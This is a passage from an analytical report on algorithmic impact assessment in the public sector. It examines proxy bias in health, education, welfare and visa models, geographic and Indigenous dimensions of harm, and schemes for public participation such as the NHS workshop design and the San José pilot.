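Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

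The score did not use race, and it predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

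The score could predict costs accurately and still underestimate how ill Black patients were, because the health system spent less on them than on others who were equally ill. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than others with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose two patients have five conditions each, but one costs $12,000 a year and the other costs $10,200 because she can't take time off work for appointments. A model that predicted costs perfectly would rank the second patient lower.

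Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including problems with transport and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' distrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

To estimate how many places were affected, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

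### What a different target changes

The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
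| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The first model would work best for an insurer that wants to find its most expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that it was a reasonable choice for the manufacturer, since the programmes exist partly to save money. But the evidence suggests that the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises. If so, the second or third target would be better even for someone who cared only about the budget.

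Doctors corrected very little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%. An assessor should ask for this comparison before accepting a doctor's decision as a safeguard.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

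*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-examined the case and found a gap by sex in addition to the one by race. A model trained on costs overestimated women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while a model trained on health did not show this gap. If the gaps by race and sex add up, the cost model would underestimate Black men's conditions most, and a table broken down only by race would not show this.

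### Do public health systems still use such proxies?

Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, still relies on costs in this way. According to *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, outreach programmes typically use models trained to predict high spending to choose whom to contact. Medicaid patients often have poor access to primary care, so someone who has never managed to see a doctor may have low costs and therefore appear healthy until an emergency. The choice of patients matters because some outreach programmes have improved health and narrowed gaps between racial and income groups by reaching patients before complications set in.

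British general practices receive much of their funding through the Carr-Hill formula, which weights payments by the modelled workload of each practice's patients. Workload has a similar weakness to cost, because people who can't get an appointment don't add to it. *Exploring the equity of distribution of general medical services funding allocations* attributes unequal funding between practices in Wales to the formula. For England, *Deprivation scores and NHS practice payment trends in England 2018–2019 to 2023–2024* suggests that practices in the most deprived areas are relatively underfunded.

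However, *Workload and funding in general practice* found that the workload part of the formula gives deprived areas more weight than newer estimates of need do, because it includes measures of long-term illness and early death. The two English findings are compatible because the first covers total payments and the second covers only one part of the formula. The newer estimates also adjust for people who need care but don't use it, so a health service can keep a proxy and correct some of its bias.

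### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked schools to submit the grade each student would probably have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject. Teachers' grades were generally generous, so Ofqual used a statistical model to keep results close to those of earlier years.

Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020) set out a model that started with the distribution of grades each school's past students had achieved in the subject. The model adjusted this distribution if the new class had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous classes. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

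Here is an invented class of 30, whose earlier exam results match those of previous classes.

| Grade | Past share at the school | Calculated grades | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| A | 10% | 3 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 9 | 10 |
| C | 40% | 12 | 10 |
| D | 20% | 6 | 3 |

Fourteen of the 30 students get a lower grade than their teachers gave them. The best student cannot get an A* because nobody at the school got one in the years the model used.

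Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) treats small classes separately, because a handful of past results is a poor guide to the next ones. Students in classes of about five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, and classes of up to about 15 got a blend of teachers' grades and the statistical model's. Private schools tend to have smaller classes and to teach more of the less popular subjects, so more of their students kept generous grades. At A level, the exams that decide university entrance, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 2 points in state comprehensives. The exception for small classes was statistically sensible, but it was enough to produce this gap without anyone having to intend it.

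The model also disadvantaged students at improving schools. Ofqual ignored whether a school's results were rising or falling because it considered such trends usually too unstable to predict the next year's results. That is a fair statistical argument, but it is little help to a student whose school really had improved. Before the results came out, an email later released under freedom of information rules had warned that the method would judge students on "their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit" (John Dickens, Schools Week, 2021).

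Ofqual had good reasons to adjust the grades. Without an adjustment, students with cautious teachers would lose out to students with generous ones, and employers could not compare the results with those of other years. The problem was that the model estimated the pattern of grades a school would probably have achieved, whereas a qualification is supposed to certify what one student can do. A table of error rates could not have resolved this, because nobody had sat the exams and there were no true grades to compare.

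In the A-level results published on 13 August 2020, the grading model had lowered about 39% of teachers' grades. After four days of protests and complaints, Ofqual and the government abandoned the model. Students received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

This removed the limit on individual students' grades but not every difference between schools. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades rose slightly more in private schools than elsewhere, and marginally more in small classes. Students in the most deprived areas also narrowed the gap with those in wealthier areas.

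### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) had a better target because it estimated students' chance of finishing high school on time, an outcome schools exist to provide. The state's education department used it to score public middle school students from 2012 to 2023. The model drew on more than 40 pieces of information, including race, family income and test results, and labelled about 11% of students high risk.

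Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 students. The score ranked them well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. (So more than two thirds of the students labelled high risk graduated on time anyway.)

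The score generally underestimated students' chances of graduating and, unusually, did so more for white students. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, the score was about 0.35 for white students and about 0.6 for non-white students. Both scores were low enough to count as high risk, but a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first. Students with disabilities and students from low-income families were at a similar disadvantage.

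Which students these errors harm depends on the label's effect. If the label brings tutoring, non-white students lose out because they rank lower than equally at-risk white students. The students who get the label are the ones harmed if it only lowers a teacher's expectations. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) follows up the newsroom's investigation, which concluded that the system may have worsened educators' views of students of colour. One person who had attended schools on the north side of Milwaukee was startled that the algorithm used race at all, and wanted the state to use such predictions to improve those schools.

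Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label helped by comparing students just above and just below each cut-off. These students are nearly identical apart from the label, so a difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the label.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +5 points | −2 to +12 points |
| Low to moderate risk | +2 points | −3 to +7 points |

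The results are consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or no benefit. They apply only to students near a cut-off, so the effect on those at greatest risk could be different. An earlier randomised trial of another warning system, in 73 schools, found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no change in suspensions or low grades.

The department recommended that schools start with high-risk students, and it offered training. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a score and did not systematically record what help students received. Without those records, nobody can tell whether students received help that didn't work or received no help at all.

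Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They built a second model that used only data about schools and districts. The 11% of students it ranked lowest had a graduation rate of 68%, compared with 61% for the 11% ranked lowest by a model that also used individual data. Many students in both groups did not graduate, so the researchers argue that a programme raising the chance of graduation by five percentage points would do about as much good in either group.

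This assumes that the help works equally well in both groups, and a school-based approach would overlook struggling students in successful schools. But targeting schools would be cheaper, need less personal data and allow help that reaches whole groups of students, such as smaller classes. Five Wisconsin schools, where more than two thirds of students were Black or Hispanic, accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. A school's past results may be a good basis for deciding where Wisconsin should hire more tutors, even though they were a poor basis for grading individual students in England.

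### When a warning makes things worse

A prediction can also prompt the wrong response. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* reports a trial of PRISM, software that gave Welsh doctors a score for each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission. The trial covered 32 practices and 230,099 people, and the practices received the software, training and support in a random order.

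Emergency admissions, which such tools are supposed to reduce, rose by 1%. Emergency department visits and time in hospital each rose by 3%, and costs by £76 per patient. Some of the extra care may have met real needs that doctors had missed. Doctors who saw a high score may also have become more cautious and sent people to hospital. Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, note that these tools have spread widely through general practice although their impact is poorly understood, and set out a new study of them.

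Before launch, an agency can write down who will act on a high score, what help they can offer and how many places they have. Salta's pregnancy predictions would have failed this basic check because they came with no stated plan for helping the girls on the list. If the agency can't start everywhere at once, introducing the system in a random order, as in Wales, costs little extra.

### Two Latin American audits

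In *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (July 2026), Galdon Clavell and Magaard published findings from an unreleased audit of a national child-welfare model. They do not name the country or the funder, but the details they give (3.9 million children, 280 variables and local childhood offices) match Chile's Alerta Niñez. The Chilean government had refused to disclose the results of that system's audit.

The auditors found that the developers had tested five possible targets and chosen separation from the family because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without being separated, because programmes are full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The score therefore favours children who resemble the agency's past cases.

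The model's headline score of 0.94 out of 1 made it look better than it was. The score measured how well the model ranked children across all possible cut-offs, but at the cut-off that local offices used, the model missed 27% of the children who were later separated. The model also scored children aged 16 and 17 every month, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data.

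Indigenous children received higher risk scores than other children, even though the model did not use Indigenous status. Citizen children were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to be predicted high-risk. The auditors suspected that migrant children were missing from the records, since many lack a national identity number. Even if error rates on recorded separations were equal across groups, those children could still be missing.

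The second case, Robot Laura, alerts hospital staff in Brazil when a patient may be deteriorating. It does this by predicting death in hospital, an outcome that is easy to record but excludes patients who deteriorate and survive. If staff respond to an alert and save the patient, the alert will count as a false alarm in the data.

The auditors examined 2,874 records from one hospital. The system predicted nearly twice as many deaths among men as occurred, and more than twice as many among women. Its developers had deliberately made it overcautious to avoid missing patients in danger. But among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the alerts for men were correct and only 39% of those for women. The system also missed a disproportionate share of the younger women who died. Results for women of all ages together would have hidden the problem. The sample included few deaths in this age group, so the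 figures are uncertain, but they justify a larger test.

### Checking the target before buying

An assessor can test whether a model's target reflects need by comparing the model's scores with a separate measure of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, sets three conditions for that measure. It must not depend on the model's target or the data behind it, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the model's own data. If no measure meets all three, the assessor should treat the result only as information and look for a better measure before reaching a verdict.

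Blood pressure readings would be a better check on the American care score than insurance claims, though neither covers people who never see a doctor. An agency could check a child-welfare score against an anonymous survey of children, including those missing from its records.

The timing of the check matters because a buyer may be unable to change the target later. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines dropout warning systems that universities buy from suppliers. A university can adjust the few outputs the supplier lets it see, but this mainly moves errors from one group of students to another. The supplier still controls the decisions that created the gaps, even if everyone acts in good faith. Before signing the contract, a university that asks about the target can still demand a different one or refuse to buy.

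## Why does territory slip out of assessments?

A model can have the right target and still fail people because of where they live. Postcodes can act as proxies for race and class, and national averages can hide local failures. Remote areas may have too few records, or too poor a connection, for a system to work there. Communities can also hold collective claims to land and to the data about it. An assessment that treats place as one more variable may detect the proxies for race and class, but it will miss these collective claims.

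### A distance that stood in for origin

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) gave risk scores to students who received a grant for living away from home, to find those who still lived with their parents. It used a simple rule that gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those whose address was close to their parents'. DUO measured this distance by postcode.

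The rule did not include ethnicity or nationality. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used software to group the 2014 students by these three facts and by how often the rule rated them high risk. They then used national statistics to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European migration background.

| Typical students in the group | Number | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
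|---|---|---|---|
| At university, far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If the high-risk ratings were spread evenly within each group, the rule assigned them to about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of other students. The only geographic input was a distance, so an assessor looking for a postcode would not have found one.

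DUO had a reason to use distance, since a student who claims to live around the corner from home may be easier to doubt than one who claims to live across the country. EU law allows indirect discrimination if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary, but Holstege and colleagues write that the rule lacked justification. They could compare ratings but not errors, because DUO had checked only 3,179 students by hand. The staff who chose which homes to visit also considered other features, such as whether the student lived in a student house, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). In 2024, after DUO had used the rule to score more than 350,000 students, the education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

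Places other than a home address can also identify a group. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose model uses people's movements. People who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block might get loans 40% of the time, compared with 60% for everyone else, and looking at any one of these places alone would not reveal the pattern.

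### How a boundary changes the finding

A system that processes benefit applications from 100,000 people could be 95% accurate nationally but only 70% accurate for the 4,000 who live in one coastal region, perhaps because its address records there are out of date.

The system makes 5,000 errors, 1,200 of them in the coastal region. The region has 4% of the users but 24% of the errors. Accuracy in the rest of the country is 96%, and raising the region to that level would add only one percentage point to national accuracy. Even if the system got every coastal application wrong, it would still be 92% accurate nationally.

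Publishing results by region would expose this, but the result depends on where the regional boundaries are. In the next table, the coastal region consists of a port town, where the system works well, and a rural interior, where it does not. The government then moves the interior into the neighbouring region.

| Region | Users | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old map:** port town and interior | 4,000 | 1,200 | 70% |
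| **Old map:** neighbouring region | 16,000 | 640 | 96% |
| **New map:** port town | 2,500 | 150 | 94% |
| **New map:** neighbouring region and interior | 17,500 | 1,690 | 90% |

If the agency investigates any region below 90%, it will open an investigation under the old map but not under the new one. Nobody's result has changed, and the system still gets 1,050 of the 1,500 applications from the interior wrong.

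Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Lettich and colleagues reduce it by repeating the test on several grids with different cell sizes and positions. For each area or combination of areas, they compare the model's decisions about people connected with it to its decisions about everyone else, then check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. In thousands of artificial datasets with a known unfair pattern, the method detected the unfairness well, but its precision in locating the places involved depended on the grid. Using it on real people would require records of their movements, which many agencies should not hold. An agency that has only home addresses can still commit to its map before it sees the results and publish those results for more than one set of boundaries.

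### Places with few records or connections

Governments sometimes lack the data to test a remote area. Some map poverty from satellite images instead, and Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used these maps to direct aid. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested the method in ten countries. In each, they trained a model on survey results from three quarters of the areas and used it to predict wealth in the rest.

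The model ranked areas well at the national level, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.83 (a perfect ranking would score 1). The range was 0.51 to 0.74 within cities and 0.40 to 0.82 within the countryside. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from villages. In a country where towns are richer, a model that could only make that distinction would rank many areas correctly, but it could not rank villages by poverty.

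These errors affected who got help in simulated aid programmes. Where poverty was mostly rural, the model tended to rank rural areas as richer than they were, so they received too little aid. In countries with more urban poverty, it could miss poor people in cities. Adjusting the predictions separately for urban and rural areas helped in some countries, but only with reliable records of which areas were urban and which were rural. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) reports that many estimates for Africa still contain substantial error, and presents methods for giving each estimate an uncertainty range. A ministry could then send surveyors where the ranges are widest.

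The alternative to a satellite map is often a proxy means test, which estimates a household's poverty from facts such as its housing and possessions. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use these tests, typically because they lack full income records, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). A flawed map may therefore still be better than what a government would otherwise use.

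An online system's error rate also leaves out people whose internet connections are too poor to reach it. Suppose another 2,000 people in the coastal region qualify for the benefit but can't load the form. The system is 70% accurate for the 4,000 who apply, but only 2,800 of the 6,000 who qualify, or 47%, get a correct result. In *Inteligencia artificial en el sector Público*, Ariza and Ruiz (2025) reviewed 83 documents on public-sector AI in Latin America and described uneven digital infrastructure across the region. They warn that governments could deepen existing inequalities of gender, territory and income, though a document review can't measure how often this happens.

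### Canada's visa triage

For a visa applicant, the most important boundary is a national border. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has used software since 2018 to sort visitor visa applications from abroad, starting with those from China and India. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the system can confirm a routine applicant's eligibility, and an officer then checks for security and criminal concerns. The system distributes the other applications among officers by complexity. Only officers can refuse a visa. The department says the system makes the eligibility check 87% faster for simple cases.

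IRCC published its AIA for the system in January 2022 and placed it at Level II, or moderate impact. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the software only sorts applications and makes positive findings. The accompanying peer review dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review does not cover everything the directive requires departments to consider.

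In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with applicants' online posts. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and used software to sort them into 42 topics. Only three topics dealt specifically with visitor visas. The researchers then closely analysed the roughly 160 posts in those three topics, about 5% of the collection.

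They use the term "jurisdictional asymmetry" to mean that the same formal rules apply to people in unequal positions, depending on their nationality, travel history and place of application. An Afghan living in Kuwait listed earlier trips to Britain and Turkey, then asked how much money to show and whether to apply alone or with the family. Another user asked whether a US visa would speed up the process. The AIA mentions bias tests for gender but contains little about nationality or wealth.

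The official description of the system suggests how such a difference could arise. Its routine cases include some people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. Few people can meet that condition in a country whose citizens rarely get visas, so an earlier approval could act as a proxy for nationality and income. Between 2015 and 2020, Britain's Home Office used nationality more directly, as an input to a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels. *When is a decision automated* notes that this practice was unknown until 2020.

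The second asymmetry concerns waiting. One Reddit user reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but Canada had already refused them once and she feared a second refusal. The AIA treats refusals as reversible, and a refused visa can be approved later, but an approval in January would come too late for the birth.

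Under the government's rules, a delay alone does not trigger an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* states that a tool needs no AIA if it neither makes nor recommends an administrative decision. IRCC therefore lists no AIA for the software that assigns study permit applications to officers, or for a similar tool for visitor visa applications made inside Canada. Neither tool can refuse an application, but sorting applications can affect how long people wait.

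The posts do not show that the visa software caused any of these problems. Das and colleagues treat the posts as individual accounts rather than representative opinion, and deleted posts are missing. People with a quick approval probably have less reason to post, and applicants who don't use Reddit or write in English are likely to be absent. The users could not see how the software had classified them. Officers made the refusals, and a rise in applications could explain much of the delay. The software may have shortened the wait for complex cases by giving officers more time for them.

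IRCC could test this with its own records by comparing waiting times and refusal rates for each country of application before and after the system was introduced, separately for routine and complex cases. Until it publishes such a comparison, the "little to no impact" rating is a better description of what the software is allowed to decide than of what applicants experience.

### Indigenous data and the duty to consult

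An Indigenous people's claim to its land, or to data about that land, belongs to the group, unlike a visa applicant's individual claim. Privacy law mostly protects identifiable individuals. A health ministry that removes every name from its records and publishes a map of addiction by district may stigmatise a whole community without identifying anyone. Indigenous data governance gives Indigenous peoples authority over how others collect, share and use data about their people, territories and culture.

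New Zealand includes this idea in its guidance for public agencies. The *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* from Stats NZ, the national statistics office, has a section based on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The guide defines Māori data as data from, by or about Māori, including data about places and the environment. Extended families, clans or tribes (whānau, hapū and iwi) own such data collectively, and removing names does not end their interest in it. Under the guide, agencies should analyse how the treaty applies and whether the system would affect Māori, or particular Māori groups, differently from other people.

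Youth Service (NEET), a public service described in the guide, shows what this would involve. It uses an algorithm to find school leavers at risk of long-term unemployment and offer them training. Between 2012 and 2018, more than 60,000 young people accepted help, a third of them after being identified by the algorithm. An ordinary privacy assessment would cover each student's school and benefit records. Under the Māori section, the agency would also work out which iwi have an interest in the combined data, what those iwi might want to learn from it, and whether they should share in decisions about the algorithm.

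Stats NZ tells agencies to start these conversations early, but also to check what Māori have already told the government. Iwi leaders receive an overwhelming number of requests for consultation, and a refusal may mean only that they are busy. The larger weakness is that agencies may adopt only the parts of the guide that suit them, and can complete the process without any iwi agreeing to the system.

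Canada has a firmer duty, though it was not written for software. In *Haida Nation* (2004), its Supreme Court held that the government must consult an Indigenous people before making a decision that could harm rights they have established or credibly claim. The stronger the claim and the more serious the possible harm, the more the government must consult. The duty does not give the community a veto.

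Federal law makes part of this an assessment requirement for major physical projects. *Assessment of Potential Impacts on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, from the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada, explains how to assess the effects of projects such as nuclear facilities and pipelines on those rights. The algorithm directive has no equivalent, although officials can list Indigenous organisations among the groups they consulted. The constitutional duty should still apply when an agency uses software to help approve mining on land that an Indigenous people claims, because the duty depends on the decision, not the tool. It is much less clear whether the duty applies to a benefits score, because the score may harm many Indigenous people without affecting any recognised collective right.

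### Body and territory

Latin American feminists connect land and personal harm more closely than either of these procedures does. Indigenous and community feminists, including Lorena Cabnal in Guatemala, use terms such as *cuerpo-territorio* (body-territory) for the idea that people's bodies and the land they live on form one whole. If a mine pollutes a river, the harm includes illness, lost crops and the extra hours women spend fetching water. Officials completing Canada's form would rate effects on health, economic interests and ecosystems separately, so they could rate each one moderate without ever describing their combined effect on a village.

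Vergara (2024), in *Latin America in a Glimpse*, describes a project that begins with the territory. Técnicas Rudas, a Mexican human rights group, and Diversa Studio, an Ecuadorian AI studio, worked with a Yaqui community in Sonora, a dry state under pressure from mining. They combined surveys and audio recordings with satellite images to track water, vegetation and nearby construction, and gave the community access to the results. Mayeli Sánchez of Técnicas Rudas says the Yaqui did not need anyone to confirm what they already knew, but a figure for the litres of water lost gave them something definite to take to the authorities. The model is preliminary and the account comes from its makers, so it is better evidence of what communities might want from AI than of what the project achieved.

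Diana Mosquera of Diversa Studio extends the argument to the equipment behind AI. Like Varon and Peña, she points to the mining of minerals such as lithium and cobalt in poorer countries, and says that only a few people benefit from it. Running large models also takes a lot of energy, and data centres often use water for cooling. Those who want assessments to include these effects argue that looking only at a system's users leaves out people who are harmed without receiving the service.

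According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, Canada's tool already includes a rating for the "ongoing sustainability of an environmental ecosystem". Officials assessing software for fishing licences would probably consider its effects on fish, but they might not consider the environmental effects of the data centre that runs it.

A total for energy or water use can also leave out where the harm occurs. If an agency's AI assistant processes five million documents a year and uses 2 watt-hours for each, it uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as three European households. The agency might consider that too small to report, but if a hundred agencies use the same data centre in a dry district, their combined demand could matter a great deal to the people who share its water supply.

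### Could anyone complete such an assessment?

One objection is that no agency could finish an assessment this wide. A town that rents software from a supplier, which rents computers from a cloud company, cannot realistically trace the cobalt in the chips. Its officials would probably copy the same vague paragraph into every form. Dutch officials already left many IAMA answers incomplete, and a longer form could leave them less time for the errors they can correct. More consultation would also add to the burden on the Indigenous leaders it is supposed to benefit.

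New Zealand limits the work with a short screening test. Agencies complete the full questionnaire only if a system may materially affect people or if they are unsure, which keeps out tools such as calendar software. However, the officials who apply the test may not know that a dataset matters to an iwi, so they could screen out a system before anyone with that knowledge sees it.

Governments could also divide the questions among different bodies.

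| Question | When to ask it | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do any inputs, including distances, stand in for origin or class? | For every system that affects people | The deployer |
| How do results differ by area, and who could not use the system? | Before launch and at each review | The deployer |
| Does the system use an Indigenous people's data or affect land they claim? | As a short check, with consultation if the answer may be yes | The deployer and the people concerned |
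| What energy, water and minerals does the computing require, and from where? | Once for each major supplier or data centre | A central purchasing office |

Environmental law offers a model for the last row. The Government of Canada proposed regional assessments in its plans to reform federal impact assessment. These would be carried out with Indigenous peoples and examine the combined effects of many projects, and each project's assessment could then draw on the regional one. A shared assessment of a data centre would work similarly, and the central office could demand information that a supplier would not give a small town.

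This arrangement makes the work feasible, but it gives people near a foreign mine little influence. They do not vote for the government that buys the software, and its purchasing office has no duty to consult them. The office could set contract conditions on where minerals come from, but suppliers would accept them only if it buys enough.

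## Why is public participation hard to build in?

Even people who live in an agency's city usually have little say over the software it buys. Agencies use the word "participation" for anything from a notice on a website to a binding vote, so an assessor needs to find out what a given agency is offering.

An agency informs people when it tells them about a system. It consults them when it asks for their views before deciding but can ignore those views. In a joint decision, the agency and the affected people share the votes or the design choices. With a veto, the affected people can stop the system on their own.

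| Scheme | What it guarantees to affected people | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A published assessment | Informing |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | A public summary from public authorities, except on policing and migration | Informing |
| New Zealand's guide | Early talks with Māori, if an agency follows the guide | Consulting |
| HUDERIA | Engagement with affected people, if a government adopts it | Consulting |
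| AI Now's 2018 design | A comment period and a right to challenge the agency | Consulting |

Agencies can involve the public more than the schemes require. For example, a Canadian department can earn points by consulting its clients, and an EU town could give benefit recipients seats on a joint committee. But none of the five schemes gives the public a veto. Under AI Now's design, a successful challenge could keep a system out of use, but residents could not stop one simply because they didn't want it.

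### A public workshop for NHS data

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022) proposes an assessment process that goes further than consultation. The institute, a British research body, designed the process for the NHS AI Lab, which was planning a national database of X-rays and scans. Companies and researchers who wanted to use the images to train or test AI would have to complete an assessment first.

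The applicants first meet for two to three hours to describe the best and worst outcomes of their system, whom it could harm and how they would reduce the harm. A data access committee then rejects applications that are incomplete, full of jargon or plainly dangerous. The rest go to a public workshop. Afterwards the applicants revise their assessment, and the committee votes on whether to give them the data. The NHS publishes the completed assessments, and applicants review theirs every two years or when the system changes significantly.

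For the workshops, the NHS recruits a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public who differ in age, gender, region, ethnicity, economic position and health. They attend a two-hour introduction to AI and the database. A different group of 8 to 12 then discusses each application.

| Minutes | What happens in the workshop |
|---|---|
| 10 | Introductions |
| 20 | The developers explain their system in plain English |
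| 20 | Panellists ask questions |
| 45–60 | Panellists list possible impacts while the developers listen |
| 25 | Panellists group the impacts and vote on which matter most |
| 10 | Break, while the developers read the results |
| 25 | The developers ask the panellists questions and outline their next steps |
| 5 | Close |

An NHS note-taker writes an account of the discussion, and the panellists check it. The committee compares this account with the applicants' revised assessment and can deny them access to the data if the two differ too much. The panellists also comment by email on the applicants' plans for reducing harm, and can advise the committee on whether to permit the system.

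The committee has at least 11 members. Two represent patients, and the deputy chair comes from a patients' rights or civil society organisation. If those three oppose an application, they need at least three more votes for a majority. The institute concedes that two patient seats may leave patients with too little power.

It estimates that a batch of five applications would cost £3,000 for recruitment, £2,000 to £4,000 for administration, and £13,800 to £20,700 to pay the panel at £20 to £30 an hour. The total is £18,800 to £27,700, or roughly £3,800 to £5,500 per application, excluding staff time and venues. This assumes that all 30 panellists attend all five workshops. With 12 at each workshop, as planned, the panel's pay would fall to about £6,200 to £9,400. For comparison, Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check before abandoning it.

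There is much less to report about results. The NHS began trialling the assessment in spring 2022, according to Ipsos (2022), the polling company that ran a related public dialogue. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI* describes the trial's purpose and says the programme is complete, but reports no findings. The institute had warned that a committee without a legal basis would depend on NHS funding. The government later cut the AI Lab's total budget from £250 million to £139 million, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024). It is unclear whether the cut affected the trial.

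### A toolkit for agencies without technical teams

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, published in May 2026, is for city agencies that can't afford a large technical team. The institute wrote it with the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies.

Staff first list the groups the system is most likely to affect and contact community organisations that work with them. Each group then attends two sessions. The first is a 90-minute interactive lecture on AI. In the second, staff present the proposed system for about ten minutes, and participants discuss their hopes and concerns for an hour. Staff then sort what they heard using a template, publish a report and share it with participants. The toolkit includes slides, scripts and consent forms, some in Spanish.

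It also lists what the sessions require, including an accessible room, interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a fee for each community organisation, but gives no total cost. Three groups of 15 people attending two 90-minute sessions would spend 135 hours in total. Paying them at the NHS rates would cost £2,700 to £4,050.

Public participation sessions don't measure what a system does. *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) explains that Data & Society had begun to call its work "impact engagement" instead of assessment. A discussion group could not have measured how often British police software produced false matches for Black women, so an agency still needs somebody to test for errors.

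### What happened in San José

The toolkit is the result of 18 months of trials. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes one of them, in San José, California. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city drove a vehicle with cameras around one district, and companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, dumped rubbish, tents and lived-in vehicles.

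The city's privacy office expected objections, so it asked Data & Society to help community organisations respond to the pilot. Most of the residents who raised concerns worked for immigrant rights. The city itself contacted organisations that represent homeless people. Residents feared that the city would use the software to punish people for living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They also questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters.

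During these discussions, the *Guardian* put the pilot on its front page. After a public outcry, the city shifted its focus from detecting tents and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

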